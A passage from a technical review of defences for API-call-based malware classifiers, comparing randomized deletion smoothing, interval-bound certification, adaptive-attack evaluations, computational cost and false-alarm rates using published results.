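The radii count edits of any kind. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. The median radius was 137, just below the maximum of 138 that a unanimous vote would give, but this is only about 0.06% of a typical file.

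Random deletion increased the share of malware missed by more than it reduced accuracy. On Sleipnir2, the undefended detector missed 1.8% of malware and the detector with 99.5% deletion missed 6.8%. On VTFeed, the formula for balanced data implies that the miss rate rose from under 2% to about 15% with 97% deletion and about 26% with 99%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a detector can work with so few bytes because some signs of malware, such as how often each byte occurs, survive deletion, and others appear in several places in a file. With 99.9% deletion, the 1,000 copies together are expected to cover $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, of the file, which is less than the almost complete coverage they claim. With 99.5% deletion, the expected coverage is about 99%, though each copy keeps only about 0.5% of the file.

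With 99.5% deletion, a trace of 100,000 API calls would shrink to about 500 in each copy, so the classifier could still estimate how often a program makes each kind of call. The random forest described at the start shows that such counts alone carry useful information. But three particular calls in a row would all survive in only one copy in eight million. Short traces would be worse, since a copy of a 100-call trace would usually be empty.

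Huang and colleagues mention API-call sequences as future work. They also describe RS-Del as incompatible with dynamic detectors, because a program with missing pieces usually won't run. A defender can avoid this problem by running the complete program and deleting calls from the recorded trace.

Deletion can also operate on units larger than bytes. When Huang and colleagues deleted whole machine instructions at a rate of 99.5%, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 instructions, each of which may contain several bytes. For an API trace that includes arguments, the natural unit would be a call together with its arguments, so changing several arguments of one call would count as a single edit.

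### Lowering the voting threshold

The defender can also flag a program when fewer than half of its copies look malicious. If the threshold is $t$, inserted calls cannot hide detected malware as long as $p^k v$ stays above $t$, so

$$k < \frac{\ln(v/t)}{\ln(1/p)}$$

With $v = 0.99$ and $p = 0.9$, lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% raises the number of covered insertions from 6 to 28. Covering 93 would require a threshold of about one copy in 18,000, which is too low to measure with a few thousand copies.

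A lower threshold raises more false alarms if nothing else changes. A benign program with 8% of its copies labelled malicious is classified as benign by a majority vote but as malicious at a threshold of 5%. To keep false positives at 0.5%, Huang and colleagues made the underlying detector stricter about labelling copies malicious. The next table shows the results on Sleipnir2 with 99.5% deletion. The insertion-only figures are approximations calculated from the published medians and the formulas above.

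| Voting threshold | Malware missed | Median radius for malware, any edits | Median radius for malware, insertions only | Median radius for benign files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 | 138 | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 | 459 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 | 597 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 | 910 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 | 1,042 | 0 |

Lower thresholds protect malware labels better and benign labels less well, but attackers have no reason to change benign labels. The radius for edits of any kind stops growing at about 580 bytes, because the stricter detector labels fewer copies of each piece of malware as malicious. The radius for insertions alone, which are a weaker attack, keeps growing.

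### Attacks larger than the certificate covers

Real attacks often change far more than a few hundred bytes. Huang and colleagues tested several of them against a detector that used 97% deletion and had a median certified radius of only 22 bytes. The table shows the share of previously detected malware that evaded the detector in at least one of five attempts.

| Attack | Median size of change | Sleipnir2, undefended | Sleipnir2, smoothed | VTFeed, undefended | VTFeed, smoothed |
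|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of code, white-box | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Noise in unused bytes, white-box | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| Appended sections of benign programs, black-box | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100.0% |

Two smaller attacks changed only a file's header. They succeeded at most 1% of the time against the undefended detector and never against the smoothed one.

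The 54.1% for appended sections is misleading. When the researchers prepared the same kind of attack on the undefended detector, then ran it on the smoothed one, it succeeded 99.6% of the time on Sleipnir2. The direct attack evidently missed changes that would have worked, as it did with Defense-GAN. Smoothing gave no real protection against this kind of attack on either dataset.

This result is a concern for API-call models, because appending large amounts of benign material to a file resembles adding many benign calls to a trace. Random deletion removes the same proportion of malicious and benign content, so it does not restore the balance between them. The other two attacks in the table succeeded less than 3% of the time when transferred, which suggests that the smoothed detector handles noise aimed at another model much better than large amounts of added benign material.

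### Random changes that preserve length

Earlier smoothing methods for discrete data mostly replaced elements without changing the sequence's length. Randomised ablation, for example, masks a random share of the elements. Its certificate covers only substitutions, because an insertion shifts every later element. Huang and colleagues adapted randomised ablation to MalConv and found that RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius when it deleted the same share of the file that ablation masked.

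SAFER, a 2020 smoothing method for text, certifies predictions against synonym substitution, but its random replacements can make a classifier less accurate. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. The paper's own method reached certified accuracies of 76.45% on film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews, but again only for word substitutions.

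### Bounds that follow the network's calculations

A defender can avoid sampling by calculating a range for the network's output. Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with an interval containing every value it could take under the permitted changes. If the final score's interval lies entirely on the malicious side of the cut-off, the network is guaranteed to label every permitted version of the input correctly, with no statistical uncertainty.

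Suppose an attacker can replace one call with another, and the two calls' embeddings in one dimension are 0.2 and 0.5. The input becomes the interval [0.2, 0.5], which the rest of the calculation uses in place of a single number. An LSTM also multiplies intervals, as when its forget gate scales the old cell state. If the gate lies in [0.6, 0.9] and the cell state in [−1, 2], the four products of the endpoints are −0.6, 1.2, −0.9 and 1.8, so the result lies in [−0.9, 1.8].

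The intervals are often wider than necessary because interval arithmetic treats each number as independent of the others. If $x$ lies in [0, 1], then $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. The excess width can build up at every step of a recurrent network.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, reduced this problem by training networks to minimise the worst-case loss computed from the intervals. They let an attacker replace every word in a film review with one of up to eight similar words, subject to a check that the result still read naturally. Half of the reviews had at least $10^{31}$ possible versions.

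| Network and training | Accuracy under a search attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, standard | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, with random substitutions in the training data | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, trained on interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| CNN, trained on interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The network's true robust accuracy lies between the certificate's lower limit and the attack's upper limit. For the LSTM trained on interval bounds, these limits are only 1.7 percentage points apart. The method reduces accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 89% to 81% for the CNN.

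Jia and colleagues also considered merging all similar words into groups, much as sequence squeezing merges calls, so that a substitution could never change the network's input. But similar words form long chains, and if every word shared a group with all its neighbours, one group would contain 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Their bounds did not cover insertions or deletions. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) added both with a method called ARC. Many altered versions of a sequence begin the same way, so ARC calculates the LSTM's state for each shared beginning only once. It then merges the states of different versions into one interval, so that [1, 2] and [10, 12] become [1, 12], and continues from there. Merging keeps the amount of calculation manageable, but the new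 interval includes many states that no version can reach.

Zhang and colleagues tested ARC on film review sentences. When an attacker could delete up to two common words such as "the" and replace up to two words with synonyms, the LSTM trained with ARC had a certified accuracy of 72.5%. The true figure, found by checking every permitted version of each sentence, was 77.0%. Accuracy on unaltered sentences was 82.5%, compared with 84.6% after ordinary training.

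Certified accuracy fell as the attacker was allowed more changes. For an LSTM trained to resist up to two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions, it was 63.7% with one change of each kind and 41.7% with five of each, which gave some sentences about $10^{10}$ possible versions. SAFER did better than ARC where both applied, certifying 86.7% of film reviews against up to two synonym substitutions to ARC's 79.6%, but SAFER's guarantees are only statistical.

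Tighter bounds exist but take longer to calculate. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes POPQORN, which encloses the products inside an LSTM between flat planes instead of in plain intervals. Zhang and colleagues found that, on an ordinarily trained LSTM, POPQORN certified 28% of the first 100 test sentences while ARC certified 5%, but POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence and ARC took 0.17 seconds. On the LSTM trained with ARC, POPQORN certified only 22% of the sentences and crashed on 45%, while ARC certified 67%. Depth also limits interval bounds. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that they become too loose to give any result for the transformer BERT.

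The insertions that Zhang and colleagues tested only duplicated words already in the sentence, but an attacker on an API-call model can insert any of 314 calls. With one-hot encoding, the interval for an unknown call would let each of its 314 entries take any value from 0 to 1, so it would include vectors that match no real call, such as a vector of all ones. Allowing 93 insertions in a window of 140 calls would take roughly 13,000 LSTM steps, which is feasible, but the resulting bounds would probably be too loose to certify anything. Intervals are better suited to replacements from a short list, such as GetUserNameA and GetUserNameW.

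## How the defences perform against an attacker who knows them

The only evidence for a defence without a certificate is how often particular attacks fail against it, and an attack can fail because it was designed for a different target. The standard white-box attack in the main study follows the gradients of the undefended LSTM. If a defence stops it, the defence may be strong, or the attack may have failed only because it did not account for the defence. To find out which, the tester needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with the defence in mind.

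### Lessons from image classifiers

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods of detecting adversarial images against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the unprotected classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the parameters. With perfect knowledge, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors. Five of them added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

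One of the ten came from Grosse and colleagues, whose statistical test inspired the call signatures in the main study. They retrained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of the examples from a zero-knowledge attacker. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than in the zero-knowledge attack.

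Feature squeezing, which sequence squeezing is based on, did little better. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, altered images of digits to fool the classifier even after squeezing. Rounding every pixel to black or white forced them to make larger changes, with an average straight-line distance of 3.86 instead of 1.38, but the attack still worked on every image they tried. Median smoothing didn't require larger changes. A detector that combined the two methods was not much harder to evade than rounding alone.

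He et al. also combined three detectors that different researchers had designed separately. The changes needed to evade all three were barely larger than those needed to evade the strongest one. This limits the value of the combinations suggested in earlier sections, such as flagging a program if either of two ensembles flags it. The minimum recall calculated for them applies to a fixed set of adversarial examples, and an adaptive attacker would make new ones that pass both checks.

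Researchers responded by testing their own defences adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, usually with simpler attacks than the original papers had used. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an older defence without adapting it to the new one.

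*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the same cycle of proposed and broken defences continues. It finds that adversarial training withstands adaptive attacks but scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### The adaptive results in the main study

In the main study, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a white-box attacker who uses the target classifier in place of a substitute. They mention knowledge of the defence only for the adaptive attacker, so "white-box" here does not necessarily mean access to the whole defended system.

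The results for adversarial retraining support this reading. The adaptive attack on that defence is the white-box attack run on the retrained network, so recall should be about the same in both columns if both used examples made against that network. But it is 48.32% in the white-box column and 11.16% in the adaptive one. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, the white-box attacker knows everything about the LSTM and nothing about the defence, so only the adaptive column tests the defended system.

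Rosenberg and colleagues tried all their adaptive attacks on all the defences and reported the lowest recall for each.

| Defence | Recall, standard white-box attack | Recall, adaptive attack | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 86.96% | 38.76% | Merging similar calls disrupts the inserted ones |
| Subsequence ensemble, retrained | 86.27% | 27.19% | New attacks resemble old ones and reach few of the models |
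| Subsequence ensemble | 86.27% | 22.72% | Insertions reach only a few of the models |
| Regular ensemble | 47.91% | 19.65% | Calls that fool one model do not fool most of the others |
| Defense Sequence-GAN | 50.49% | 13.18% | The generated sequence closest to altered malware is malicious |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.78% | 11.68% | Altered malware stays close to the original |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.36% | 11.65% | New attacks leave the same traces as known ones |
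| Adversarial retraining | 48.32% | 11.16% | A network that has learned old examples recognises new ones |

The other ensembles fall in the same range, from 18.23% for bagging alone to 24.15% for bagging with subsequences.

The nearest-neighbour method's recall drops the most, from the highest in the first column to one of the lowest in the second. The two attack-specific defences, signatures and retraining, rank last. The white-box column is therefore a poor guide to choosing a defence, except in the case of sequence squeezing.

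An adaptive attack succeeds 61.24% of the time against the best defence, sequence squeezing, which is about four times the 15% claimed in the paper's summary. If every malware author used the adaptive attack, about 68% of all malware would get past sequence squeezing, including the malware that the classifier misses without any attack. The figure would be 77% for the retrained subsequence ensemble and about 90% for signatures or a single retrained network.

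### Why the real figures are probably lower

The adaptive attacks on sequence squeezing, Defense Sequence-GAN and the nearest-neighbour method work in rounds, and Rosenberg and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it had not succeeded after ten rounds. More rounds could only have lowered the recall, so sequence squeezing's recall of 38.76% is an upper limit on its robustness against this attacker. The study doesn't report how many attacks succeeded in each round, so it is unclear whether success had levelled off by the tenth.

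The attack on sequence squeezing also seems to target the wrong quantity. As the paper describes it, the attacker alters the original trace and the squeezed trace separately, then compares the classifier's scores for the two. The real defence receives one trace, squeezes it, and compares the scores for those two versions. An attack may therefore pass the attacker's comparison and fail the defence's, or the reverse. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in many evaluations, where even perfectly optimising the attacker's stated goal would not reliably have beaten the defence. They recommend attacking the full defence as a single system wherever possible.

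The attack on the ensembles has a similar weakness. The attacker targets the nine models one after another and puts all the added calls into one trace. But the ensemble decides by the average of the nine scores, and calls chosen to fool one model may counteract those chosen for another or push them out of position. Attacking the average directly would probably work better.

Later work also suggests that the attack used in all these tests was far from the strongest possible. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a new attack that chooses more carefully where to add calls. The target was a newer, undefended detector that combines convolutional layers with an LSTM. When the attacker could lengthen a trace by at most 20%, the older attack evaded the detector in 65% of cases on one set of malware, and the new one in 97%. Without a tight limit, the older attack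 needed an average of 202 added calls and the new one 27.

Sequence squeezing led the other defences by almost 12 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the lead to its smaller vocabulary, which gives the attacker fewer calls to choose from. But the lead is less certain than the gap suggests, because each defence was tested against a different attack, and a defence looks better than it is when the attack is poorly designed.

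An attacker who knows more should never do worse. The adaptive tests do pass this basic check, since every defence in the study has its lowest recall in the adaptive column. The original evaluation of Defense-GAN on images failed it because the defence seemed stronger against better-informed attackers.

### What a partial defence is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues reply to doubts about imperfect defences that blocking most attempts is still valuable, and they distinguish between an attacker with one specific piece of malware and an attacker with an arsenal. How far the reply holds depends on how often the attacker can try. If a defence blocks each attempt with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

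$$1 - q^k$$

The table applies this to the results for sequence squeezing.

| Attempts | Standard white-box attack ($q$ = 86.96%) | Black-box attack ($q$ = 48.57%) | Adaptive attack ($q$ = 38.76%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 51% | 61% |
| 2 | 24% | 76% | 85% |
| 5 | 50% | 97% | 99% |
| 10 | 75% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

An attacker who ignores the defence needs 7.7 attempts on average to get through, while one who adapts to it needs 1.6. The defence blocks fewer than half of the adaptive attacker's attempts.

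The assumption that attempts are independent fits an attacker with many programs better than an attacker with one. An attacker with ten unrelated pieces of malware, any of which would serve the purpose, has close to ten independent attempts. With one program, a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. In the extreme case, the defence would always stop 38.76% of programs and never stop the rest, so an attacker committed to one program would have a 61% chance of success however often they tried. The truth probably lies between full independence and this extreme, and running the attack several times on each program, with different random positions for the added calls, would show where.

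Even the single-program case may be too favourable to the defender. An adaptive attacker with a copy of the defended system can test each version privately and release only one that passes, so the defender never sees the failed attempts. Recall then measures how much work the attacker has to do, or how many programs they have to give up on, rather than the share of released malware that the defence catches. The study's threat model permits this kind of testing because it allows unlimited queries.

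A partial defence is more useful when attackers can test their malware only against the defender's live system. Each blocked attempt gives the defender a sample to analyse, and the attacker may lose the program, the server it connects to and the advantage of surprise. This favours defences that run on the security company's own servers and reveal little about their verdicts. However, that protection comes from how the system is deployed, so it would also help a classifier that had none of these defences.

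### An attacker who knows the method but not its settings

The main study considers a black-box attacker, who knows neither the classifier nor the defence, and an adaptive attacker, who knows both. It has no equivalent of Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker. A realistic attacker may well fall between the two, since the methods are public but the trained systems are not.

Carlini and Wagner test this case by training a substitute for the defended system on separate data, attacking the substitute, and checking whether the resulting adversarial examples also fool the original. They consider the test informative when a defence stops an attacker who ignores it but fails against one with full knowledge of it. Sequence squeezing, the subsequence ensemble, the nearest-neighbour method and signatures all meet that condition to some degree.

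Secrecy would probably help sequence squeezing only a little. An attacker could compute embeddings from other API traces and use the same algorithm to merge calls. Many of the resulting groups would match the defender's, because pairs such as CopyFileA and CopyFileW belong together in any collection of Windows programs. It is harder to predict which call will represent each pair, since the published algorithm doesn't specify this.

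A defender could also choose the representatives at random for every trace. Xu and colleagues tried something similar for images by varying the cut-off at which a pixel becomes black or white. An attacker who prepared for three cut-offs at once still succeeded in 46.5% of attempts when any wrong label would do, but the changes were so large that many of the images were unrecognisable. That would be an obstacle for an attack meant to deceive people as well as the classifier, but a malware author doesn't need the trace to look natural to a human.

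### Later attacks on behaviour classifiers

In *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, Tan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested three of the main study's defences with a new attack. The attack inserts groups of related benign calls and uses a substitute model to learn which groups are most misleading. The target was an LSTM trained on the AndroCT collection of Android traces.

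| Defence | Success of the new attack | Success of three older attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial retraining | 60.6% | 29.6% to 51.5% |
| Sequence squeezing | 61.2% | 30.3% to 52.7% |
| Defense Sequence-GAN | 62.1% | 31.2% to 54.2% |

Tan and colleagues give the result for the undefended LSTM only in a chart, without the exact number. On the same data, their attack succeeded against an undefended CNN 64.4% of the time. They also average the success rate over four undefended models for each of two datasets, and the higher average, apparently for AndroCT, is 67.5%. If the LSTM's rate was similar, the defences lowered it by between 2 and 7 percentage points. That is a very small benefit, especially as the attack lengthened traces by only about a fifth.

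The 61.2% for sequence squeezing is close to the 61.24% success of the adaptive attack in the main study only by coincidence, since the two results come from different attacks on different operating systems. The attack by Tan and colleagues isn't tailored to any of the three defences, so an adaptive version might succeed more often.

Tan and colleagues may also have tested only part of sequence squeezing. They describe the three defences as ways to make a classifier more robust and don't explicitly aim to detect adversarial examples. If they left out the comparison of scores, they tested only the merging of calls, which does little against unrelated benign calls. Their result is strong evidence against merging alone and weaker evidence against the full method.

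The older attacks succeeded less often, and they delete or replace entries in the log. Making the same changes to the program could break the malware. Tan and colleagues only insert calls. They also altered the source code of 80 exploit programs and report that all 80 compiled and evaded the classifiers.

As a possible remedy, they suggest extracting the critical parts of a trace and discarding the rest. The behaviour-unit filter, which Zhan and Tan helped to develop, is based on this idea. The new attack would be a much harder test of the filter than the random insertions in its published evaluation, because the filter might keep some of the inserted groups as complete benign units.

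The same malware can produce a different trace each time it runs, depending on the network, the timing of its threads and the other software on the machine. An attack computed from one recorded trace might therefore evade detection on one run and fail on the next. If this happened often, the variation would protect defenders without any special method.

Digregorio and colleagues found that it offers limited protection. They altered malware files, ran them again in Cuckoo Sandbox and counted an attack as successful only if the new trace evaded the detector. Between 57% and 99% of runs evaded detection, depending on the strategy and the limits on added calls, though the highest figure comes from a small group (72 of 73 runs). In the largest test of their better strategy, 1,018 of 1,571 runs (65%) evaded detection. The altered programs kept their original behaviour in 89% of cases, which the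 researchers consider a lower limit because some of the differences may be ordinary variation.

These tests suggest a simple defence, although they included none of the kind discussed here. A defender could run a suspicious program several times and flag it if any run looks malicious. If each run had a 65% chance of evading detection, independently of the others, 27% of altered programs would evade detection in all three of three runs. Runs of the same program are unlikely to be independent, and the attack is already designed to handle several possible behaviours at once, so the gain would be smaller. Each extra run would also add another chance of a false alarm.

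### Evaluations from 2026

Recent work has improved the testing of malware detectors in general more than the testing of defences for API-call models. Ponte and colleagues did not attack the behaviour model in their OBELISK pipeline because they thought no effective manipulations were available for it. The results from *Tarallo* suggest that such an attack is now possible, although the method would need adapting to a model that takes complete sandbox reports as input.

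*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests nine defence configurations on detectors that update themselves as software changes, over five monthly updates. Results against one type of attack did not predict results against another. Adversarial training was essential against an attack that changes the detector's numerical features directly. Against an attack that alters the program file, it helped only marginally and greatly reduced detection of unaltered malware. The undefended detector already resisted this second attack surprisingly well.

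The evidence closest to API-call models comes from *Delphi Scanner* (2026), a detector that extracts sequences of API calls from a program file without running it. It resisted three kinds of manipulation, including injected benign calls, which reduced recall only modestly. The paper describes these calls as noise, so they seem closer to the random insertion in the main study, which most defences handle well, than to an attack that chooses calls for their effect on the classifier.

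### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, the attacker targets the complete system. For sequence squeezing, an attack should count as successful only if the same trace receives a benign label and passes the score comparison. The tester should first give the attacker every parameter, then repeat the test with an attacker who knows the method but has to train a substitute model.

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attacker's search was strong. A tester can check this by plotting the attack's success against the number of rounds and the number of added calls, and increasing both until the curves level off. The test should also include methods that don't rely on gradients, because Tramèr and colleagues found that they sometimes succeed where gradients give poor guidance. This matters for API calls, since replacing a call with its representative or looking up the nearest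 neighbour leaves the attacker without a smooth gradient to follow. If examples made for the undefended classifier fool the defended one more often than the adaptive attack does, the adaptive attack is too weak.

Altered traces also have to correspond to programs that work. The tester should rerun at least a sample of the altered programs several times and check that they still do what the originals did. Otherwise the attack's measured success rate may include changes that no malware author could make. Restricting the attacker to a few convenient changes is the opposite error, and can make a defence look stronger than it is.

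Adaptive attacks take expert labour. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate them, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents built on large language models could break image defences. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. With a stronger model, the figures were 54% and 21%. These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. Automated attacks are a useful first check, because a defence that such an agent can break is clearly weak. A defence that survives still needs testing by people who have studied it.

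## Training cost, inference cost and false alarms

Rosenberg and colleagues rate the overhead of each defence as none, low or high, once for training and once for inference, which means classifying new traces. They give no timings to support these ratings. The ratings can also mislead, because "high" covers both an ensemble that always needs nine times the usual computation and a nearest-neighbour search whose computation depends on how much data the defender stores. Counting operations gives a better comparison.

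### Work for one window

At each call, the LSTM multiplies its 128-entry hidden state by four square matrices, one for each gate and one for the candidate content. For a window of 140 calls, this takes

$$140 \times 4 \times 128^2 \approx 9.2 \text{ million}$$

recurrent multiplications. The one-hot input adds little if the software looks up the weights for each call. If it multiplies all the zeros as well, the total is about 32 million.

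A retrained network needs the same computation at inference as the original. Call signatures need one pass through the network and 136 lookups, one for each run of five consecutive calls in the window. Sequence squeezing needs 140 replacements and two passes, or 18 million multiplications. An ensemble of nine needs nine passes, or 83 million multiplications, but with enough hardware these can run in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait nine times as long. With hard voting, the defender can also skip the remaining models once five agree.

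Randomised deletion needs as many passes as there are copies, but the copies are short. For a network whose work grows in proportion to length, $N$ copies with deletion probability $p$ cost about as much as

$$N(1-p)$$

full passes. With 1,000 copies, that is 100 full passes at 90% deletion but only 5 at 99.5%, which is less than the ensemble needs. The 4,000 further copies for a certificate add 400 or 20 passes.

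Defense Sequence-GAN compares each window with 400 sequences, which takes 56,000 position checks, far less work than an LSTM pass. Generating the sequences takes much more computation, at least 400 passes if each generator were an LSTM the size of the classifier. But the sequences don't depend on the input, so the defender can generate them once and store them with the classifier's labels. The method's computation at inference would then be among the lowest, despite its "high" rating, though its poor accuracy still rules it out. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* describes the search through the generated samples as very time-consuming, but gives no timings.

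### The cost of finding a neighbour

Comparing one window with 54,000 stored windows takes 7.6 million position checks, about as many operations as one LSTM pass. The comparisons can run in parallel, whereas the LSTM has to process its 140 steps in order. The defender can also store the LSTM's score for each training window, so no network has to run at inference. At this scale, the nearest-neighbour method may therefore be no slower than the undefended classifier. Searching all 360,000 samples that the researchers had prepared for training and validation would take about 50 million checks, equivalent to between five and six LSTM passes.

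These figures assume one stored window per sample and no search index. An average trace has 714 windows, so storing every window from 54,000 programs would mean storing 38.6 million windows. Checking every window of a new trace against all of them would take about 3.9 trillion checks, almost 600 times as many operations as running the LSTM on the same trace.

Memory use depends on the encoding. At two bytes per call, 54,000 single windows take 15 MB and the full traces take about 11 GB. In one-hot form, with four bytes per entry, even the single windows would need 9.5 GB.

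Rosenberg and colleagues suggest grouping the stored windows into clusters and searching only the closest ones. With $n$ windows in $k$ clusters of equal size, searching one cluster takes about

$$k + \frac{n}{k}$$

comparisons, which is lowest when $k = \sqrt{n}$. For 38.6 million windows, that is roughly 12,400 comparisons, or 1.7 million position checks. Searching the ten closest clusters would take about 10 million checks, again close to one LSTM pass.

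The researchers still expect overhead to be a problem for large training sets, and they warn that comparing inputs only with the cluster centres would lower detection. An approximate search can also miss the true nearest neighbour, particularly with one-hot distance, because one inserted call may put a window in the wrong cluster.

### Published timings

The closest published measurements are for detectors that read program files. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives the time per file for several versions of MalConv, the raw-byte detector used in earlier experiments.

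| Version of MalConv | Seconds per file, CPU | Seconds per file, GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Random deletion, 20 copies | 0.274 | 0.028 |
| Random deletion, 100 copies | 1.424 | 0.147 |
| Vote among separate chunks | 0.054 | 0.024 |

On a CPU, running time rises in proportion to the number of copies. A GPU processes many copies at once, so 20 copies take only about 1.3 times as long as the undefended detector. Using 100 copies instead of 20 barely improved how well the detector separated malware from benign files.

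Twenty copies can be enough for a certificate if the vote is unanimous. The 95% lower bound on the malicious share is then $0.05^{1/20}$, or about 86%, which certifies the result against five inserted elements at a 90% deletion rate. Thousands of copies would raise that number only to six, so a defender could start with a few copies and add more only when the vote is close.

Chunk voting splits a file into chunks, classifies each one and takes the majority label. The method needs little compute because the network reads each byte only once. Its certificate covers one continuous block of inserted material, and an attacker can still change the majority label by adding about as much material as the original file contains. Inserted calls scattered through an API trace would affect many chunks, so the certificate would offer little protection against them.

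Huang and colleagues timed random deletion on a 1 MB file, using 1,000 copies at 99% deletion. Making the copies took 8.79 seconds on a CPU, and running the network took 0.043 seconds on a GPU. They describe their code as unoptimised. Drawing a random gap to the next surviving byte, rather than deciding whether to keep each byte, should speed up the copying because it would take about a hundredth as many random numbers at this deletion rate.

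Certifying all 13,904 files in the Sleipnir2 test set took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file. The undefended detector classified them in 5 minutes, about 0.02 seconds per file. Certification on VTFeed took 500 hours, about 65 seconds per file. A defender who only wants a label can skip the certificate, which uses four fifths of the copies.

Methods that rebuild the input can also be slow. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) reports that a defence based on a diffusion model took 7.98 seconds per image, compared with 0.97 seconds for spatial smoothing, one of the squeezers that inspired sequence squeezing. A diffusion defence for traces might also be slow, but the times for images don't carry over directly.

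For many defenders, the model accounts for little of the total processing time. *PAD* (2023), which presents a hardened detector for Android apps, reports average times of 1.72 and 8.91 seconds per app on two datasets with one processor core, and 0.52 and 2.79 seconds with six. The researchers did not time the other defences separately because all extracted the same features and the machine-learning part ran very fast.

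The main study records each program for two minutes. Assuming a processor that performs 10 billion multiplications a second, the LSTM would take about 0.7 seconds to process an average trace, squeezing would take 1.3 seconds, and an ensemble would take 5.9 seconds. Using the ensemble instead of the single LSTM would lengthen the whole analysis by only about 4%.

### Training work

Squeezing needs very little preparation. Merging 314 calls into 157 groups takes about 4.5 million distance calculations even if the program recalculates every distance after each merge. In 32 dimensions, this is roughly as much arithmetic as 16 LSTM passes. Setting the threshold takes longer, because the defender has to score all 54,000 training samples in both original and squeezed form, which takes 108,000 passes. If a training step takes about three times as much computation as a classification, this scoring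 takes less than one round of training on the same samples.

The nearest-neighbour method needs only stored samples, while Defense Sequence-GAN needs two GANs. An ensemble takes nine training runs, or eighteen if the defender first trains each network normally and then retrains it on adversarial examples. The nine networks take up only about 8 MB.

In one-off retraining, the defender generates adversarial examples and then trains the network again. The computation needed to generate the examples depends on how hard they are to make. If each of the 14,000 examples covers one window and needs two insertions, generating them takes less computation than one round of ordinary training. If every window needs all 93 permitted insertions, it takes as much as 24 rounds.

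Repeated adversarial training makes new examples in every round. If the defender attacks only the malicious half of the data and each attack takes $k$ gradient steps, training costs about

$$1 + \frac{k}{2}$$

times as much as usual, or six times for 10 steps. *PAD* also found that adversarial training took much longer than standard training because the search for altered inputs runs in every iteration. Defences that trained against several attacks took longer still.

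To build call signatures, a defender has to scan about 2.7 billion five-call sequences in 27,000 benign traces of average length, plus the sequences in the adversarial examples. This explains the "high" rating for training, although each sequence needs only a lookup. With the study's threshold, the defender can list the sequences in the adversarial examples and delete any that also appear in a benign trace, without storing all the benign sequences.

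The search for behaviour units could take much more computation. A dataset of 54,000 windows contains about 58 million candidate runs of 3 to 10 calls, and checking each against every window would take more than 3 trillion comparisons. Ranking the candidates with a trained shapelet model avoids this exhaustive search.

### False alarms and rare malware

Small differences in the false positive rate matter when a detector checks many programs. The next table converts the main study's false positive rates into false alarms per million benign traces and lists the miss rates derived from accuracy. The last two columns show what share of alarms would be real if 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 programs were malware and nobody attacked the classifier.

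| System | False alarms per million benign traces | Malware missed | Real alarms, 1 in 100 | Real alarms, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, or with signatures | 8,900 | 15.5% | 49% | 8.7% |
| Retrained once | 9,100 | 15.5% | 48% | 8.5% |
| Sequence squeezing | 9,900 | 17.4% | 46% | 7.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 13,200 | 23.0% | 37% | 5.5% |
| Defense Sequence-GAN | 38,500 | 67.1% | 8% | 0.8% |
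| Regular ensemble | 8,100 | 14.0% | 52% | 9.6% |
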